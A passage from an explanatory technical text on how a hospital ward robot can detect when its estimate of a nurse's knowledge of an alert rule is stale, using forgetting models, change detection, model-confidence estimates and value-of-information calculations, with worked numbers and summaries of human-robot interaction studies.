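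This step also affects when the filter resets. When one person predicted, right after the lesson, that the robot would go out of its way to cross mud, her answer cut the total weight to 0.24 and forced a reset. If she instead gives that answer a week later, and the fresh particles lie evenly over the whole sphere, they keep 72% of their weight on average. The total then falls only to 0.38, which is above the threshold of 0.3. The fresh particles' share of the weight rises from 30% to 55%, so the estimate moves without a reset. That seems right, since a strange answer is less surprising from someone who has had a week to forget.

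Mixing treats forgetting as all or nothing, as if a person either remembered the whole lesson or had never attended it. More plausibly, she remembers that the robot dislikes mud but not how long a detour it will accept. The program can represent this by storing each demonstration's constraint with its date and letting its $\kappa$ shrink over time:

$$\kappa(\Delta) = \kappa_0\, e^{-\lambda \Delta}$$

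It then recalculates the weights from $b_0$ at the start of each session. Immediately after the robot's detour, the particle for "mud costs nothing" keeps 17% of its weight. With $\lambda = 0.05$, that figure rises to 41% after two weeks and 64% after four, as the lesson's effect decays. Each constraint can have its own $\lambda$, and a new demonstration of the same point can restore the constraint's $\kappa$ to its full value.

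Neither version is based on a measured rate. Narayan's retest comes closest to measuring one for these tasks, but it used a single interval of about a day and divided 30 people among three groups, so it can't provide a value for $\lambda$.

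## Deciding that the estimate is stale and re-estimating

A robot that has to guess how fast people forget will sometimes guess wrong, and a nurse's beliefs about the robot can also change for reasons unrelated to memory. The robot therefore needs a way to notice when its estimate of her beliefs is no longer accurate. It then has to choose between asking her what she believes, explaining the rule again, and leaving her alone.

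### When an old estimate does harm

An estimate is *stale* when it has drifted far enough from the person's model to change what the agent ought to do. So whether the ward robot's estimate is stale depends on how much loss its mistakes would cause. Suppose attaching the explanation to a "door closed" alert causes a loss of 1, in the nurse's time and patience. A bare alert causes no loss if she knows the rule. If she doesn't, it causes an average loss of 4, because some of these alerts are about blocked doorways, which nobody will then clear. These losses are invented, like the probabilities.

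If $p$ is the probability that she knows the rule, a bare alert has an expected loss of $4(1-p)$. This is less than 1 only when $p$ is above 0.75, so the robot should explain the rule unless $p$ is above that level.

More generally, let $C(a, m)$ be the cost of action $a$ when the person holds model $m$. Let $a_b$ be the best action according to the stored estimate $b$, and $a_*$ the best action according to $b_*$, the estimate the robot would hold if it had allowed for everything that has happened since. The stored estimate is stale if

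$$\sum_m b_*(m)\,\bigl[C(a_b, m) - C(a_*, m)\bigr] > 0$$

The left side is the expected cost of acting on the old estimate. For a robot that still relies on 0.888 while the nurse forgets at a rate of 0.05 a day, it grows as follows:

| Days without evidence | Up-to-date estimate | Expected cost of a bare alert | Best choice | Cost of relying on 0.888 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.888 | 0.45 | Bare alert | 0 |
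| 2 | 0.803 | 0.79 | Bare alert | 0 |
| 7 | 0.626 | 1.50 | Explain | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.198 | 3.21 | Explain | 2.21 |

After two days the stored number is wrong but harmless. Whether it is too stale to use depends on the decision. If a bare alert to an uninformed nurse carried a loss of 2 instead of 4, the limit would be 0.5, and the estimate would stay usable for 11.5 days.

Research on self-driving cars supports judging errors by their effect on decisions. In *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024) had a simulated car predict the surrounding traffic in 96 scenes of 20 seconds each. They ranked the scenes by prediction error, the distance between the predicted and actual paths of the other vehicles, and also by regret, which compares the car's action with the one that would have been best in hindsight. Rewards are hard to compare across scenes, so their preferred version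 of regret uses the probability that the car's planner would have chosen each action had it known what the other vehicles would do.

Only 35% of the 20 scenes with the largest prediction errors were also among the 20 with the highest regret. In one scene with a large error, the car kept expecting a distant vehicle to change lanes, but this didn't affect its own driving. Retraining the predictor on the 20 highest-regret scenes cut the collision cost in difficult test scenes from 10.8 to 3.8, while retraining it on 20 random scenes cut it only to 7.2. However, there were only three difficult test scenes, and both sets of training scenes reduced average regret equally.

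Nakamura and colleagues could calculate regret because they already knew what the other drivers had done. The ward robot has to decide before it sees how the nurse reacts, so it can only use expected losses.

Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022), in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, apply a similar criterion to false beliefs. Their planner treats a false belief as relevant only if it changes which actions the person could take or what effects an action would have. In one example, a person leaves the kitchen to fetch pasta, which she won't add until the water is salted. While she is away, a robot salts the water and turns on the stove. When she returns, she can see that the stove is on but not that the water is salted, so the robot tells her about the salt and doesn't mention the stove.

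In tests on two simulated tasks, 87.5% of the starting situations included a false belief, but only about 62% of the plans needed a message. People would correct many of their mistakes just by looking around. The planner assumes that the robot knows exactly what the person believes, and it sends a message whenever a false belief is relevant, even if the interruption would do more harm than the mistake. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) describes a later planner of this kind and recommends it for short face-to-face interactions. Neither planner handles the case of a nurse who has been away for a month.

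### Elapsed time and known events

Elapsed time is the simplest reason to revisit an estimate. With a decay rate of 0.05 a day, the estimate falls from 0.888 to 0.75 in 3.4 days. The robot can calculate this in advance and start attaching the explanation on the fourth day without any new evidence about the nurse. Gebellí and colleagues store a date with every concept, so each concept could have its own deadline for re-estimation.

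The deadline depends only moderately on the shape of the forgetting curve. It is 4.5 days if the estimate decays toward 0.2 instead of zero, and 1.7 days with the power law. The rate of forgetting matters more, since the estimate would take 23 days to fall to 0.75 if 5% of the nurses who know the rule forgot it each week instead of each day.

Some events call for a new estimate at once, however recent the old one is. After an update to the door rule, for example, the robot can revise its estimates without waiting for a nurse to act on the old rule.

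An incident is harder to interpret. Suppose that a blocked doorway delays help to a patient, half the nurses hear about it, and 80% of those who hear the story without already knowing the rule learn it. If the estimated probability that a nurse knows the rule was 0.626, it rises to $0.626 + 0.374 \times 0.5 \times 0.8$, or about 0.78, which is just enough for a bare alert. But stories change as people retell them, and she may have heard instead that the robot's camera is broken, so the robot should treat an incident as a reason to find out what she believes.

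A nurse who is away for a long time may forget what she knew, and she also misses whatever happens while she is gone. If the robot announced a new rule during her leave, the chance that she learned it from the announcement is close to zero, not 0.8. A robot that records only the date of the announcement will misjudge that chance, so it also needs to record who was there.

### What a surprising act adds

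People also reveal changes through what they do. Engineers measure the *surprise* of an act as the negative logarithm of the probability the agent assigned to it. In base 2, the unit is the bit, so an act with probability one half has a surprise of one bit.

Suppose that a month after the robot's last evidence about the nurse, it sends her a bare "door closed" alert, and she goes to look for a shut door. A nurse who knows the rule does this with probability 0.1, and one who doesn't know it does so with probability 0.7. The robot's reaction depends on whether it allowed for forgetting in the meantime:

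| | Estimate left at 0.888 | Estimate decayed to 0.198 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the act | 0.167 | 0.58 |
| Surprise | 2.6 bits | 0.8 bits |
| Estimate after the act | 0.53 | 0.03 |

The robot that left its estimate alone is surprised mainly because it skipped the prediction step. The other robot expected her to have forgotten, so her behaviour does not surprise it, and its estimate ends up much closer to the truth. That robot would also have attached the explanation from the start.

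A good transition model already accounts for expected changes, so surprise is most useful for detecting changes the model leaves out, such as when a colleague tells the nurse that the robot has new cameras.

A single surprise can also be a coincidence. Even if the estimate of 0.888 is exactly right, about one alert in six will lead to a search for a shut door. A robot that discarded its estimate after every surprise of 2.6 bits would repeatedly throw away good information.

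### Adding up small surprises

A *cumulative-sum test* adds up weak evidence until the total is hard to put down to chance. According to Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, E. S. Page pioneered methods for detecting such changes as the data arrive, in papers of 1954 and 1955. The test compares the current estimate with a specific alternative. If $y_t$ is what the nurse does after alert $t$, the running total is

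$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln \frac{P(y_t \mid \text{alternative})}{P(y_t \mid \text{current estimate})}\right)$$

It starts at zero and can't fall below zero, so a long period of expected behaviour doesn't hide a later change.

Suppose the current estimate is 0.888, held fixed throughout, and the alternative is 0.5. A search for a shut door has probability 0.167 under the current estimate and 0.4 under the alternative, so each such search adds $\ln(0.4/0.167)$, or 0.87, to the total. If the robot records only whether she makes such a search, any other response subtracts 0.33. With a threshold of 2, three searches in a row set off the alarm, because the total goes from 0.87 to 1.74 to 2.62.

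Other sequences can also pass the threshold. With all sequences included, a nurse who doesn't know the rule sets off the alarm after 4.6 alerts on average, and one who knows it sets off a false alarm about once in 316 alerts.

This threshold is too high for the ward, even though it produces few false alarms. Suppose the robot responds to an alarm by asking the nurse about the rule, at a cost of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.8, the first search would be enough to raise an alarm. The robot would find an uninformed nurse after 1.4 alerts instead of 4.6, which reduces the cost of misleading bare alerts by about 13. It would also ask an informed nurse a needless question every ten alerts, at an average cost of 0.04 per alert. The lower threshold is therefore better if nurses lose the rule more often than about once in 330 alerts.

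For a single nurse, ordinary updating gives much the same result as the cumulative-sum test, since her first search already lowers the estimate from 0.888 to 0.53, well below the limit for a bare alert. The test is more useful for checking the transition model across the whole ward. If only one nurse behaves unexpectedly, the cause is probably specific to her. If nurses across the ward with an estimate of 0.888 keep searching for shut doors, the assumed decay rate is probably too low, and the robot should re-estimate the rate instead of correcting its estimates one by one.

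### Allowing for a sudden change

Ordinary updating corrects the estimate slowly once the robot is nearly certain. Suppose that the nurse sends a porter after each of the next four alerts. Each time, the odds that she knows the rule go up sevenfold, so the estimate rises from 0.888 to 0.99995. Then a colleague convinces her that the robot uses cameras. She starts searching for shut doors, but each search only cancels the update from one porter. After three searches, the estimate is still 0.98.

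Adams and MacKay's method avoids this problem by keeping track of the *run length*, the number of observations since the last sudden change. The agent doesn't know the run length, so it keeps a probability for each possible value $r_t$. After each new observation $y_t$, a run either continues or ends:

$$P(r_t = r_{t-1}+1,\; y_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1},\, y_{1:t-1})\; \pi_t\, (1-H)$$

$$P(r_t = 0,\; y_{1:t}) = \sum_{r_{t-1}} P(r_{t-1},\, y_{1:t-1})\; \pi_t\, H$$

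Here $\pi_t$ is the probability of the new observation, given only what the agent has seen during the current run. The *hazard* $H$ is the chance that the run ends at this point. It can depend on the run's length, but it is constant if changes are equally likely at any time. The agent then rescales the results so that they sum to one. For a run of length zero, it discards what it had learned and starts again from its prior, the estimate it would hold about someone new.

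When the hidden state is whether the nurse knows the rule, the method reduces to an extra prediction step. Suppose there is a 0.02 chance of a sudden change before each alert, and a changed nurse has a 0.2 chance of knowing the rule, as at the beginning. Before each alert, the robot replaces its estimate $p$ with $0.98p + 0.02 \times 0.2$. After the four porters, its estimate is 0.997 instead of 0.99995. The three searches then lower it to 0.88, 0.49 and 0.12.

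The robot learns faster from the nurse's change of behaviour because it always allowed for some chance that she would change. It can also raise the hazard when it knows there has been an incident. At a hazard of 0.5, a single search would lower the estimate from 0.997 to 0.18.

Adams and MacKay demonstrated the method on measurements from drilling a well, daily stock-market returns and the dates of coal-mining disasters. These series contain far more data than the few responses a nurse gives in a week, so the assumed hazard would influence the result much more on the ward. The method also treats what came before a change as irrelevant to what comes after, which poorly describes a nurse who has picked up one false belief about doors and still remembers everything else about the robot.

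### Acts that have another explanation

The methods so far attribute surprising behaviour to a change in what the nurse knows. She may instead have carelessly misread the alert. She may have a new goal, such as checking the fire doors, and so be looking for shut doors even though she knows the rule. Or her behaviour may depend on something the robot's model can't represent.

One way to allow for such cases is to have the agent estimate how well its model of the person is working. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, do this for a small drone that flies around a walking person. The drone predicts her steps with a formula like the one Tian and colleagues used for commands to a robot arm, plus an extra factor $\beta$:

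$$P(u \mid x; \beta, \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x, u; \theta)}}{\sum_{\tilde u} e^{\beta Q(x, \tilde u; \theta)}}$$

Here $u$ is a step, $x$ is her position and $\theta$ is her goal. Researchers usually fix $\beta$ in advance and interpret it as a measure of how rational people are. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as the drone's confidence in its own model. When $\beta$ is high, the model gives the best step a probability close to one, and when $\beta$ is zero, every step is equally likely.

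The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of $\beta$ and updates them by Bayes' rule as the person walks. Between observations, it evens out these probabilities slightly, so that older evidence counts for less. When her movements stop fitting the model, low values of $\beta$ become more probable, so the predictions spread out and the drone keeps further away. The drone can also estimate $\beta$ and the person's goal together. If it can't re-estimate the goal all the time, Fisac and colleagues suggest using a fall in confidence to decide when to do so.

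They tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with a simulated drone flying through each recording. When the drone's model was complete, estimating $\beta$ did no harm. When people walked around spilled coffee that the drone didn't know about, the drone that estimated $\beta$ almost always kept a safe distance and reached its target sooner than drones with $\beta$ fixed at a high or low value. When people walked to a goal missing from the drone's list, the drone that estimated $\beta$ was several seconds faster with no loss of safety.

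The tests don't show how people behave around the drone, because they used recordings that couldn't react to it. They also concern where people walk, which a motion-capture system recorded about 235 times a second, whereas the ward robot would have to judge its model from a few responses a week. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this work with faster computation, which would not help a robot that has too little evidence.

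Confidence and surprise are easy to confuse. Suppose that the nurse can respond to an alert in four ways:

| Response | Probability if she knows the rule | Probability if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a porter | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Looks for a shut door | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Switches the robot off | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Does nothing | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Suppose also a 0.1 chance that this model doesn't apply to her today, in which case all four responses are equally likely. If she looks for a shut door, the estimate falls from 0.888 to 0.58. Without this allowance, it would fall to 0.53. The chance that the model doesn't apply rises only to 0.14.

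If she switches the robot off, the surprise under the ordinary model is much greater, at 6.6 bits. The estimate stays at 0.888 because the two kinds of nurse are equally unlikely to do this, but the chance that the ordinary model doesn't apply rises to 0.74. Explaining the door rule again would be pointless, and the robot should find out what is wrong instead.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to a robot arm that learns what people want. The arm estimates $\beta$ separately for each candidate goal. If the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold for every candidate, none of them explains what the person did. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot collaborating with someone should then stop and ask, while one that only receives occasional corrections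 could ignore the correction and carry on.

Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup. When they kept the cup away from a laptop, which was on the arm's list of things people might care about, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the right goal. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which weren't on the list, confidence was low for every goal. But from a different starting position, some of the movements away from the body also avoided the laptop, which led to high confidence that these people cared about the laptop.

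In a further study, 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it. Estimating confidence led to better behaviour than learning equally from every push when the arm's model couldn't explain the corrections (p = 0.001), but there was no significant difference when it could. The tasks involved only a few possible preferences, and Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot that considers more preferences is more likely to find a wrong explanation that happens to fit.

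This could easily happen on the ward if a nurse knows the door rule but believes that the robot calls a porter by itself. She therefore sends nobody, as do 90% of uninformed nurses but only 30% of informed ones. After three such alerts, the robot's estimate of the probability that she knows the rule falls from 0.888 to 0.23. The robot explains the rule again, which doesn't correct her actual mistake. Its confidence in its model stays high because one of its two candidates, that she doesn't know the rule, fits her behaviour well.

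Carelessness should affect only some of her responses, and a temporary goal should stop affecting them once she has achieved it. But a belief that the robot's model can't represent may produce the same response every time. If repeated explanations of the rule don't change what she does, the robot should stop explaining and ask her an open question.

### Asking, explaining or staying silent

The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects the outcome to be if it learns something before it decides. A question may therefore be worth asking even when the robot already knows which action looks best.

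Suppose that a question costs 0.4 and reliably reveals whether the nurse knows the rule. If she doesn't, the robot explains it, which costs another 1, and the explanation always works. The expected costs are

$$\text{silence: } 4(1-p), \qquad \text{explanation: } 1, \qquad \text{question: } 0.4 + (1-p)$$

The question is cheaper than silence when $p$ is below 0.867 and cheaper than explaining when $p$ is above 0.4. Starting from 0.888, the best choice changes over time:

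| Days since the last evidence | Estimate | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about half a day | Above 0.867 | Bare alert |
| From half a day to 16 days | 0.4 to 0.867 | Ask, then explain if necessary |
| More than 16 days | Below 0.4 | Explain without asking |

After 16 days, the nurse has probably forgotten the rule. Asking would most likely lead to an explanation anyway, so it would only add to the cost. The answer is most valuable at a probability of 0.75, where silence and explanation cost the same. It saves only 0.75 even then, so the robot should never ask a question that costs more than that.

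When the robot should stop asking depends heavily on the forgetting curve. It should stop after 25 days if forgetting returns the estimate to 0.2, and after 114 days if forgetting follows the power law. Designers who haven't measured forgetting can be fairly sure that the robot should ask after a week, but not whether it should still ask after two months.

Explanations don't always work. If an explanation has only a 0.8 chance of success with a nurse who doesn't know the rule, its expected loss is $1 + 0.2 \times 4(1-p)$, including the harm when it fails. A robot that can't ask questions should then stay silent until its estimate $p$ falls to 0.69. If it can ask, it should start after 1.6 days, because each explanation prevents less harm on average.

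The quality of the answer matters even more. Suppose that, as in the earlier test question, 90% of informed nurses and 20% of uninformed ones answer correctly, and that explanations always work. If the robot explains only after a wrong answer, asking is worthwhile only when the estimate is between 0.67 and 0.8, which is from about day two to day six.

Asking the nurse whether she understands the door reports is even worse. Self-ratings are unreliable. In the earlier example, 70% of informed nurses and 60% of uninformed ones said yes. Her answer saves at most 0.075, so it might not be worth even a single tap on her phone.

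These calculations cover one alert, but an answer or an explanation usually remains useful for longer. If three alerts are due before anybody's knowledge changes, silence towards an uninformed nurse could result in a loss of 12. Silence is then better than a question only if the probability that the nurse is informed is above about 0.96, so the robot should ask straight away even at 0.888.

The loss from a question also depends on when the robot asks it. A nurse handing out medication might lose far more than 0.4, while one finishing her paperwork might lose almost nothing. The robot doesn't need the answer until the next alert, so it can wait for a quiet moment before then. If an alert comes first, the robot should attach the explanation when the estimate is 0.626 and an interruption would cause a loss of 0.75 or more.

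### Choosing how to re-estimate

The easiest way for the robot to get new evidence is to ask the nurse a direct question, as long as the question is about the robot and not about her confidence. "What does 'closed door' mean?" is better than "Do you understand the alerts?" If several beliefs could explain her behaviour, an open question may reveal one that the robot hadn't considered. However, a nurse who can repeat a rule may still fail to apply it.

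A *diagnostic test* checks whether she can use what she knows. The robot might show her an open doorway with a trolley across it and ask her what it would report. A test takes longer than a direct question, so on the ward it makes sense mainly for rules that apply often or cause serious harm when misunderstood. It also leads people to expect help. When Lee and colleagues gave people tests and the right answers but no further teaching, some said they wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Because a test can also teach her, the robot has to update its estimate again after giving the answer.

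Restarting from the prior requires no effort from the nurse, but it discards everything the robot has learned about her. If the robot reset its estimate to 0.2 for all 30 nurses on a ward after a week without evidence, it would explain the rule to every one of them, for a total loss of 30. If each nurse's true chance of knowing the rule was 0.626, asking her first would reduce the total to about 23. Restarting is still much better than relying on the old estimate, which would lead the robot to say nothing, for a loss of about 45.

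Restarting is better when the old evidence no longer applies, for example when a different nurse has taken over the phone. In less clear cases, the robot can mix the old estimate with the prior, as it does when it allows a small chance of a sudden change. A particle filter can add new guesses to the old ones for the same reason.

Revising only the affected facts preserves the most of the existing estimate. If an update changes the door rule, the robot can keep its estimate that the nurse knows what the "I handle it" button does. Gebellí and colleagues' list of separately dated concepts would allow such a revision. The planner by Favier and colleagues uses a similar principle to decide what to tell a person. Like a search for a minimally complete explanation, it looks for the smallest set of corrections that leaves no relevant false belief, which in the kitchen example is only the correction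 about the salt.

The difficulty is deciding which facts an event affects. People who learn that one rule is false often change other beliefs too, as Vasileiou and colleagues found with everyday explanations. A nurse who discovers that "closed door" has changed its meaning may begin to doubt the robot's corridor reports, whose meaning has stayed the same. If the robot revises only the door rule, its record of her other beliefs may be wrong. It could also become somewhat less confident in that record, and ask about one of those beliefs when it next has a good reason to question her.
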